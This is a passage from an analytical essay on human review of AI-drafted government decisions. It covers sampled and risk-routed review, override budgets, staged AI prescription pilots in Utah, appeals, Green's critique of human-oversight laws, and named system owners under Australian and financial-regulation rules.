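The best test of whether sampled review improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a court-like body that reviewed the work of its own judges, not software. The Board decides disputes over veterans' benefits, most of them about disability compensation. In 1998 it set up a quality review programme in which experienced staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

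Because cases were selected for review at random, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts, or on how often the courts sent cases back for another decision (a remand). The estimates were precise enough to detect a worthwhile improvement.

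This result is worse than the sampling arithmetic would lead us to expect. Reviewing a sample can't correct the cases left out, but it should at least improve the ones an expert reads. The programme apparently failed because it also had to produce the "accuracy rate" that the Board reported to Congress and the public, and every error the attorneys recorded lowered that figure. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors.

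The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported accuracy of 91–95% for more than a decade. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes the Board's method of counting errors as extremely deferential to the judges. When the reviewing attorneys found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case was still sent back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time.

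The share of all the decisions that were wrong may be lower than three-quarters. Veterans probably appealed the weakest ones, and a court can send a case back because the judge explained the decision badly, even if the veteran isn't entitled to the benefit. But remands should be uncommon among decisions that expert reviewers have specifically cleared of legal error.

Judges who know that someone may check any draft might write all of them more carefully. That would improve the reviewed and unreviewed cases equally, so the study could have missed this benefit. The high remand rate suggests that many errors remained despite any such effect. The effect would be even smaller with AI drafts, because the chance of review doesn't change how software writes, although it might make the officials who approve the drafts more careful.

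David Ames, who used to run the review office and co-wrote the study, said the Board was spending talented attorneys' time on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the programme mainly served to reassure Congress. It could do so even when the judges' workload rose sharply. The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 (85,288, up from 52,661) and still reported 94% accuracy, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

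The Board has since changed its process. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Board checks a random sample of drafts each month and monitors what happens to its decisions in court, but had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors. Without that assessment, an agency can measure its errors accurately every month and still repeat them.

A benefits department could easily repeat the Board's mistake with AI. If the team that runs the software also decides what counts as an error, it can report 95% accuracy by counting as errors only the drafts that no reasonable official could have written. The department would find some of the errors this leaves out if it compared the cases its reviewers passed with later appeal results.

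### Choosing the cases most likely to be wrong

An agency that can't review every case can send officials the ones where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. Engineers call this routing. Routing by risk uses facts about the case. For example, the agency might send officials every refusal, or every claim from someone with a rare condition. Routing by confidence uses the software's confidence score for each draft and sends officials those below a threshold.

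The invented agency could afford 50 reviewers. They had time to spend 4.5 minutes on every draft or ten minutes on each of 450,000 drafts. In the table, we keep the earlier detection rates (30% at 4.5 minutes and 60% at ten) and assume that reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct drafts at either speed. For the routing row, we also assume that 80% of the wrong drafts are among the 450,000 sent for review.

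| Arrangement | Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Every draft, 4.5 minutes | 50 | 15,000 | 19,000 | 54,000 |
| 450,000 random drafts, 10 minutes | 50 | 13,500 | 8,550 | 45,050 |
| 450,000 routed drafts, 10 minutes | 50 | 24,000 | 8,200 | 34,200 |
| Every draft, 10 minutes | 111 | 30,000 | 19,000 | 39,000 |

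When cases are routed well, 50 officials leave fewer wrong decisions than 111 officials who check everything. The 50 correct fewer errors, but they also introduce fewer because they see far fewer correct drafts. Hurried review of every draft is worse than no review.

These results depend heavily on the 80% figure. If the software's score were no better than chance, routing cases by score would correct only as many errors as the random row shows. The table also counts all errors equally. An agency that gives more weight to wrong refusals should send officials more of the refusals, even if that corrects fewer errors in total.

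Selective review also changes the agency's legal position. Under UK law, the 550,000 claims that no official looks at would be solely automated decisions, so the four safeguards would apply, along with the stricter conditions for health data described earlier. A disability benefits office may therefore be unable to use the cheapest arrangement lawfully.

### When the software is confidently wrong

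Confidence scores help only if wrong drafts tend to get lower scores than right ones. Software that misreads one type of medical report may misread it the same way every time and give each draft a high score. None of those drafts would reach an official, even though these are the errors that a person reading the report could most easily correct.

Louise Yorke tested a routing rule in *Beyond Accuracy*, a November 2026 study of public-service AI (not the paper of the same name about AI overseers). Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, then compared the results with human coders' labels. Across eight setups, including some prompts without examples and one that asked the model to reason step by step, accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

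Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that a person should review any label with a score below 0.99. With the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of labels. The unflagged labels were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all labels. By those figures, the flagged group contained about two-thirds of the labels that differed from the human coding, so the rule would be a real help to reviewers.

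With step-by-step reasoning, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of labels. The rest were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for all labels, so the rule was no longer useful. Across the eight setups, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

If the invented agency's software varied that much, the same threshold could require one full-time official or 46. An engineer who changed a prompt would in effect decide how many reviewers the agency needed, perhaps without knowing it.

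The way Yorke extracted the score may explain part of the problem. When the model reasoned before answering, the score may have come from a point before the final label, so it may not have measured confidence in that label. The study also tested only one model on one task and didn't observe human reviewers. The human labels aren't always the only sensible ones, since a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis could count as crime or social welfare. The figures therefore don't show how well routing would work for benefit claims, but they are a good reason to retest a threshold after every software change.

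An agency could instead run the software several times and send officials the cases where the answers differ. In Yorke's test, all eight setups gave the same answer to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, but that answer differed from the human coders' label for 191 of those 908. Those 191 were about half of the default setup's differences from the human coders, and this method would have sent none of them to an official.

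The remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random. The agency's yearly sample of 1,825 claims can also provide this check if it is drawn from all claims, not only the flagged ones. With 45% of drafts flagged, the sample would include about 1,000 unflagged claims. About 18 of those would be wrong if routing worked as well as in the table, compared with about 50 if the score were no better than chance.

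The officials who check these claims shouldn't know which ones the software flagged. An official who knows the software didn't flag a claim may expect it to be right and look less carefully.

### Saving overrides for the cases that matter most

Officials may not be able to change every draft they disagree with. A caseworker can't move a family into housing that is full, and a manager may tolerate only a limited number of departures from the software's recommendations. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period the official sees how much good an override would do, and either uses one or saves it.

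The best rule is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. With τ periods left, including the current one, and *k* overrides in hand, that value is

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

*V* is the total benefit the official can expect from the remaining periods. The formula compares entering the next period with all *k* overrides and entering it with one fewer.

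Suppose a caseworker has one override left. For half of households, the default placement is best. For the rest, an override would add two, four or six months of stable housing, each equally likely. If one more household is still to come, a saved override is worth two months on average, so the caseworker should use it now for any gain of at least two months. If two more households are still to come, a saved override is worth three months on average, because the caseworker will have two chances to use it. The caseworker should then save it rather than use it for a two-month gain.

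How often the caseworker should override depends on how unequal the gains from overriding are. If most overrides help a little but a few prevent a catastrophe, the caseworker should hold back and save overrides for those few cases. Waiting achieves little when the gains are all similar, so the caseworker should then override early and routinely. Pokharel and colleagues prove, for a broad class of cases, that multiplying all the gains by ten wouldn't change how often to override, because the value of waiting would also be ten times larger.

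The model suits scarce housing better than benefit claims. In the model, the official can see the gain from an override at once, whereas a benefits officer may need 30 minutes with the file to find out whether there is any gain. A homeless family also usually has no legal right to a particular scarce place, but a claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit is normally entitled to it. So a benefits officer who knows that a refusal is wrong shouldn't let it stand to save an override for someone else.

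Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers inferred the usual practice by training a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the usual practice in 21.3% of placements.

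Caseworkers' overrides varied with the space available in transitional housing. After a week in which 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would deny a household the transitional place that the tree predicted were 19% lower. The odds that they would move a household up from a shelter were 10% higher, though that result was statistically weak. These results fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that caseworkers give out more places when more are available. The researchers treat them only as a consistency check.

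The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and caseworkers overrode more often in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most other months. These findings are descriptive and don't establish a cause. Officials who expected similar gains from each override might well use them early in the week or fiscal year, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. Households that waited over a weekend might also have been in more unusual situations by Monday.

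Nobody recorded the usual practice, so the decision tree may have mislabeled some decisions as overrides. The data also don't show whether households did better when a caseworker departed from the usual practice. But if officials do ration their disagreements, a claimant's chance of a correction could depend on how many other drafts the officer has already changed that week. A department that limits overrides, formally or through a manager's disapproval, should check whether this happens.

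### Checking everything at first, then less

Some schemes start with a person approving every case and relax the checks as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI system from a company called Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
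- In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The pilot ends in October 2027. The system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne, so most errors should be limited and reversible.

The reviewers are also unusually well placed to disagree. They are physicians, who could have written the same prescription without the software.

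Even so, reviewing 100 cases can't establish much about rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, the first 100 would have a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones, and 500 would have a 61% chance. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but agreement can also reflect deference, and the figure doesn't show how serious the other 4% were.

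Numbers this small would be almost meaningless for the invented agency, which decides about 4,000 claims every working day and would get through Utah's first 500 cases in about an hour. It makes more sense to decide when to relax checks by the error rate than by the number of cases. The agency could check every draft until it had reviewed enough to estimate the error rate for each main group of claimants, then relax the checks only for groups with an acceptable rate. It would also need a rule for restoring the checks if a later sample showed that errors had risen.

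Utah holds the company responsible for the system at every stage. Under its agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is fully responsible for monitoring the system, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm from the system's outputs. Someone harmed in the third stage can therefore pursue a claim against the company, even if no physician looked at the prescription.

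Another Utah pilot, with Legion Health, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions and combines several ways of choosing cases to review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a clinician to approve the first 250 requests and others to closely check the next 1,000 after the fact. Reviewers then audit a random sample each month. Cases with warning signs such as suicidality or pregnancy go to a clinician immediately, and patients can ask for human review at any time. The random sample could reveal errors that warning signs and patient requests don't.

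Doctors have objected to applying this approach to renewals at all. In a letter about an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, the Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. That answers only part of the objection, because a patient whose dose has slowly become wrong may give consistent answers, and nothing would then trigger a referral.

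### Waiting for people to appeal

Appeals select cases differently, because the person affected decides that something is wrong. Claimants often know things that the officer doesn't and that aren't in the software's data, such as how far they can walk on a bad day. An appeal can therefore catch an error even in a case that the software scored as certain.

But people leave many wrong decisions unchallenged. Michigan reversed about 44,100 MiDAS fraud findings that nobody had appealed, even though people accused of fraud have more reason to appeal than most claimants. That number doesn't measure what share of the wrongly accused did appeal. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, though doing so is usually easier than appealing.

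Appeals also uncover almost no wrong approvals, because hardly anyone complains about receiving money they weren't entitled to. Suppose 30,000 of the invented agency's 50,000 errors are wrong refusals and 20,000 are wrong approvals. If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and won, appeals would correct 3,000 errors, or 6% of the total. If half of them did, appeals would correct 15,000 errors, still only 30% of the total.

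Those who do appeal may wait years. SIEPR reports that veterans' disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve. In one quarter of 2016, officials counted 7% of cases as resolved because the veteran had died.

An agency also can't work out its error rate from the appeals it loses; it needs to review a random sample of cases. As in Michigan, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for everyone else could be much lower. It could also be higher among people too ill or frightened to challenge a refusal.

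Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a related argument about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They say due process must do more than give opportunities to people who have "the capacity to seize them", and must also cover how courts organise themselves to decide accurately at scale. But the institution's own checks failed too in the veterans study, which Marcus worked on, so an agency probably needs both appeals and sampling to check each other.

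If AI makes appealing easier, the agency will find more of its errors, but its officials will also have more weak appeals to read.

After a successful appeal, the agency can search for similar cases, as it would after finding that errors in its random sample shared a cause. If a tribunal found that the software had misread one type of medical report, that one appeal could lead the agency to correct several hundred decisions, including decisions about people who never complained.

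## Can an official answer for a system instead of each decision?

System-level accountability makes a named official, usually the person who runs the software, responsible for looking for faults in it and explaining its results across all claims. Officers who handle one file at a time don't have that job. If the agency finds that the software misreads one type of medical report, it can correct hundreds of claims at once. If system-level accountability were enough, the agency could stop putting an officer's name on every refusal.

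### What a person can do in a single case

Some legal tests are rules that a computer can apply perfectly, such as a savings limit of £16,000. Others are standards, which need judgment. If the test is whether a claimant can walk 50 metres safely, somebody has to decide what counts as safe for that claimant.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) sets out the case for human judgment before criticising the policies that rely on it. Social workers, police officers and benefits officers must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, which the political scientist Michael Lipsky called their "essential paradox". Fixed rules help officials treat people equally, but they fail people whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

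Suppose the woman in the invented benefits office example can walk 50 metres but sometimes faints on the way, and the form has no box for fainting. An officer who phoned her would probably hear about it within a minute.

This argument is weaker than it was in 2022. Green was writing mostly about risk scores and fixed rules, which can't use information they have no field for. A current language model can take a letter about fainting into account and could send her a follow-up question. But the department would still have to test whether the model detects such details reliably.

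The argument that people are owed reasons depends less on how good the software is. Telling this woman that the system is right 95% of the time explains why the department uses it, not why she was refused. Software can write an explanation for her, but she can't hold it to account for giving the assessor's report more weight than her own doctor's. An officer who weighed the two reports can explain that choice, and might realise while explaining it that the refusal was wrong. Green also cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones, and felt dehumanised by them.

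An officer who must approve each refusal can also block it. If a policy is producing absurd results, any of 50 officers reading files might object. This safeguard has a poor record, because investigators in Michigan and tax officials in the Netherlands mostly applied the bad rules they were given. But if nobody reads the files, the agency may not learn of a bad rule until claimants complain.

These reasons still apply when the error rate is low. Even if only 0.5% of the invented agency's decisions were wrong, 5,000 people a year would need somebody to listen to them.

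### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They comprised 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. He found three approaches:

- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise that an official keeps the discretion to decide, as Canada's Directive does for its higher-impact systems.
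- Seven require the human's part to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these gives people much protection. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer, and many of the most controversial systems already had a person making the final decision. Giving officials discretion doesn't help if they override the software in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

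The documents that require meaningful involvement don't define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that officials usually have the authority already and tend to use it badly. Explanations often make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

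Green also objects that, even with excellent reviewers, a promise of human oversight can make a bad system look safe enough to adopt, and then managers and suppliers can blame the reviewer when it fails. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using software that officials constantly have to correct. If a system is unjust in itself, as he believes police facial recognition is, catching its errors would only make it easier to defend.

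Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about the score's accuracy and fairness, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score that can't change any decision has no use. That is a little strict, because a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without determining the rest. But he is right that the court let judges use a tool it didn't fully trust, with little evidence that they could correct for its faults.

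### Has later evidence supported Green?

Green wrote that the "vast majority" of research suggested people couldn't oversee algorithms reliably. Several later findings described above support him. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and most bail judges in one large American city did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. Even very experienced radiologists often followed an AI's wrong suggestions.

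Other findings don't fit as well. Grimon and Mills found that child protection teams in Colorado made better decisions with a risk score. The judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, probably did better than the recommendations alone, and Allegheny County's call screeners kept the racial gap smaller than the algorithm alone would have made it.

The Colorado result is weaker evidence against Green than it looks, because it only shows that a score helped officials. Oversight policies are supposed to ensure that officials correct the score. The Wisconsin and Allegheny findings count against him more directly. Green acknowledged an earlier study in which Allegheny's screeners caught many of the software's errors, but he treated it as an exception.

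Some officials can review AI decisions effectively, especially when they have information that the software lacks. But an agency can't assume that its own officials can. Green's proposal depends only on this second point, because it calls for agencies to produce evidence before they rely on human review.

### Justification first, then public approval

Green wants agencies to complete two stages before they use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing, openness about how the algorithm works, and how much harm an error would do.

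| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

In the two "mostly or only people" cells, the agency would start with people deciding alone and add the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them. Green suggests testing people's use of the algorithm with members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. If the agency goes ahead, it should keep monitoring how officials respond to the algorithm.

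In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting, then votes. For national agencies, he suggests the procedure US regulators use to make rules, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to those comments.

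A disability claim needs a lot of discretion, so the benefits office would start in the right-hand column. Even with very good software, it would have to show that officers decided better with the software than without it. That isn't an unreasonable burden, because the test on closed claims described earlier would take one official little more than half a year. A finer comparison would take longer.

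Green's starting point is harder to defend. When the evidence is unclear, he would have people decide alone by default, but they also make mistakes, and nobody asks them to prove their accuracy first. If officers working alone get 10% of claims wrong and the software would get 5% wrong, waiting a year for the software to be approved also harms people. It would be fairer to measure the error rates of both.

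Green's openness condition would also exclude a lot of current software, because it requires access to an algorithm's code, training data and development history. Few departments that buy a commercial language model could get all of that. They could still test how well it decides claims, which is arguably more useful to them.

Public approval is unreliable when it is based on bad information. Robodebt went through Cabinet, and investigators later found that an official had misled the people preparing the proposal. Someone outside the agency would therefore need to check the report. Approval also can't catch faults that appear later, when the claims or the software change, so somebody has to keep answering for the system after the vote.

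### Australia names an owner for each system

Australia has partly created that job. The Digital Transformation Agency's December 2025 *Standard for accountability* requires each federal agency to have at least one accountable official, and an accountable owner for every use of AI that the government's policy covers.

The accountable official is responsible for carrying out the policy across the agency and tells the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) about high-risk uses. The use case owner is responsible for one use, such as software that drafts benefit decisions. The owner must assess its likely impact, regularly monitor and evaluate the use, and update the assessment when necessary.

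The agency also keeps an internal register with the owner's name and email address, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and the date of the last assessment. High-risk entries must include the dates of the last and next reviews. The agency shares the register with the DTA every six months.

The earlier version had no such owners, a gap that the new version closes, at least on paper. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, the earlier policy "does not make AOs [accountable officials] responsible for the agency's AI use cases". Unless an agency chose to give them that responsibility, an accountable official could do everything the standard required even if the agency's benefits software got thousands of claims wrong.

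Agencies can still divide the responsibility so that it is unclear who is accountable. They may split the owner's role between business and technology staff, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends that they consider doing so. The owner can also delegate the work. Sharing the work makes sense because few people understand both disability law and machine learning. But suppose a business manager chose the confidence threshold above which no officer checks a draft, and an engineer then changed a prompt so that nearly every draft passed it. Each could reasonably blame the other's decision for any resulting errors. An agency that splits the role needs to decide beforehand who answers for the result.

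The official responsible for a system can also change over its lifetime. A register that lists only the current owner won't show who was in charge when the errors began. Robodebt investigators were still working out who had done what a decade after officials designed the scheme. Keeping the old entries, with dates, would take almost no effort.

### What financial regulators think

Bank regulators have openly discussed similar problems. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought overall accountability was more important than having a person in the loop. According to the article, regulators warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They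 wanted firms to make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

Some of the firms agree. The Bank of England (2026) summarised discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These firms would save money by employing fewer reviewers, so their agreement is weak evidence.

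The regulators' remarks also don't justify removing reviewers. In draft guidance a month later, the Financial Stability Board suggested that a person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and gave health insurance claims as an example. Disability claims are much like these. The draft describes effective overseers as people with enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It also suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything.

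The final guidance, published in October, went further. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB asked for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that require an AI agent to get a person's approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for the Carltona principle too, because a minister can rely on an official's common sense, while the FSB apparently doesn't think firms can rely on an agent's.

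The FSB holds that somebody must answer for the whole system and that people must also approve some of its actions. A government that quoted only the May remarks would leave out half of that position.

### What the official would need

Making an official answerable for a system achieves little if the official can't find out what the system is doing or change it. At a minimum, the official needs a published error rate, the authority to stop the system, and a budget for review, and must face consequences if they fail. Existing rules provide for some of this.

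| The official needs | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A published error rate | Canada's Directive makes departments publish information about how effective a system is | It needn't be an error rate |
| Authority to stop the system | Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it | They may not be the people who answer for its results |
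| A budget for review | The AI Act requires support and training for overseers | No minimum time or money |
| Consequences for failure | UK regulators can fine or ban senior managers in finance | Doesn't cover government departments |

Australia's standard for accountability contains none of the four. It requires monitoring, but the register is internal and agencies don't have to include an error rate. Agencies report high-risk uses to the DTA, but the notification is expressly not meant to stop them from going ahead.

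Measuring the error rate is the cheapest item on the list because it needs only a random sample. But someone other than the owner should decide what counts as an error, or the agency could repeat the mistake of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The owner would also need these figures to meet the Tameside duty if courts begin applying it to software.

Stopping the system is much more disruptive than it sounds. Suppose the invented agency has 50 officials left and the owner switches the software off. About 83,000 claims arrive each month, and at 30 minutes per claim, the officials can decide 12,500 of them. After one month, more than 70,000 people are waiting. An owner who knows this will be very reluctant to switch the system off, even with the formal authority to do so.

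The owner therefore needs a way to stop part of the system. The Financial Stability Board describes "kill switches" that range from complete shutdown to handing work back to people gradually. If the fault affects only claims with one type of medical report, and those are 5% of the total, deciding them by hand takes about 2,100 hours a month, or a third of the officials' time. That is difficult but possible. An agency can't do even this if it has let nearly all its experienced officials go.

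The review budget also has to cover corrections. In the earlier example, a sample showed that software had misread the same form in about 11,000 claims. Deciding those claims again would take 5,500 hours, or nearly four officials for a year. If the owner has to request the money for this work after finding a fault, the owner has a strong temptation not to look for one.

Consequences are the hardest part to design. An owner can't reasonably lose their job over a single wrong refusal, since any system of this size will produce thousands. But punishing owners when the error rate rises would encourage them to underreport errors.

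UK financial regulation offers a better test. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named person is responsible for each important part of a firm, and regulators can act against that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. They fined him for how he had supervised a supplier, and didn't have to link him to what happened to each customer's account.

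Reasonable steps for the owner of a benefits system might include sampling claims, investigating the errors, and asking for money to fix them. An owner who did all this and was refused the money would have a good defence, and the refusal would suggest that whoever controls the budget is responsible.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks the regime doesn't fully cover cases where an AI tool behaves unreasonably, because such tools increasingly make their own decisions. It is still unclear exactly which steps would be reasonable for software that can behave in ways its owner didn't expect.

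### Who gets the blame

When a system has no accountable owner, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that Green cites. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

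Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

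The chief had a point, because nobody should arrest a person on a computer match alone. But he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Senior officers who give detectives such an unreliable tool should expect some of them to believe it, and the detectives hadn't chosen to buy it. Green thinks operators can still be responsible, depending on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to catch the error.

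In the invented agency, each of the 50 officials approves 20,000 drafts a year, spending 4.5 minutes on each. About 1,000 of those drafts are wrong, and at that speed an official catches 300 of them. If one of the other 700 reached the newspapers, the agency could truthfully say that an official had approved it and failed to notice the mistake. Disciplining that official would be unfair, because the other officials miss about as many mistakes and chance mostly determines whose become public.

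Experiments suggest that ordinary people share this tendency. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against customers or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake.

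Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale. They gave the person 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. In one study, participants imagining themselves in the team assigned themselves 59 points when they worked with an AI and 48 when they worked with a colleague. The effect was about as large for a minor filing error as for falsified financial information.

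One reason seems to be that participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. That perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. Nyilasy and colleagues found no sign that people took the blame because AI threatened their self-worth.

The result is surprising, because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. It also seems to conflict with older research, cited by Green, in which automation made operators feel less responsible. Both findings could be true, since someone operating a machine may feel less in control at the time and still accept the blame when asked about it afterwards. It's also easier to accept blame for an imaginary loan than for a real one that could lose you your job.

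These experiments don't fully test Elish's idea. Participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so they couldn't blame the manager who bought the AI or the company that made it. The human in the story also worked as the AI's partner, not as a reviewer with a few minutes per file. The studies weren't preregistered, although the effect appeared in all four. They show that people hesitate to leave responsibility with a machine, so it's important for an agency to decide in advance which human will be responsible.

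Blame does sometimes reach the people in charge, as it eventually did after Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. But by then thousands of people had been harmed, and in Australia it took years. A named owner would give investigators somewhere to start while the harm was still small.

### Answering for a million decisions

The main objection to system-level accountability is that the official responsible for a system may not, in practice, answer for any of its individual decisions. If a system makes a million decisions and the agency's target is a 5% error rate, it can make 50,000 errors and still meet the target. A woman whose claim was wrongly refused could be one of those errors, and the official would never have heard of her. Loftus raises a version of this worry about finance in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* A named senior manager remains legally accountable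 for what an AI system does, but it's unclear how that person can meaningfully carry out that responsibility when the system works faster than any human could oversee.

One reply is that we already hold people responsible on this scale. Under the Carltona principle, ministers answer for far more decisions than they could ever read, and we don't expect the head of a hospital to attend every operation. But a patient also has a surgeon who can explain what happened, and a minister has officials who can explain individual decisions. Without such people, the person at the top would have to answer alone.

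A stronger reply is that per-decision review has the same problem on a smaller scale. The realistic alternative to an owner with a million decisions is an official with 20,000. That official can't remember most of the claims, doesn't know which 700 errors got through, and couldn't fix the software even if they knew. The owner can find out how many decisions are wrong and why, and prevent similar errors. If answering for something includes being able to change it, the owner is in a better position to answer for most errors than the official who signed the decision.

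An owner can also answer for more than the system's average error rate. The agency could make the owner publish error rates for each main group of claimants and explain why 5% is acceptable when a wrong refusal can leave a disabled person unable to pay rent. It could also require the owner to report publicly how many refused claimants asked for a person to reconsider, how long they waited, and how many turned out to be right.

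The objection still holds for the explanation owed to each claimant. An owner can tell the woman how the software treats claims like hers, and can make sure an officer with enough time and authority reviews her claim if she asks. But the owner can't tell her why her claim failed until somebody reads her file.
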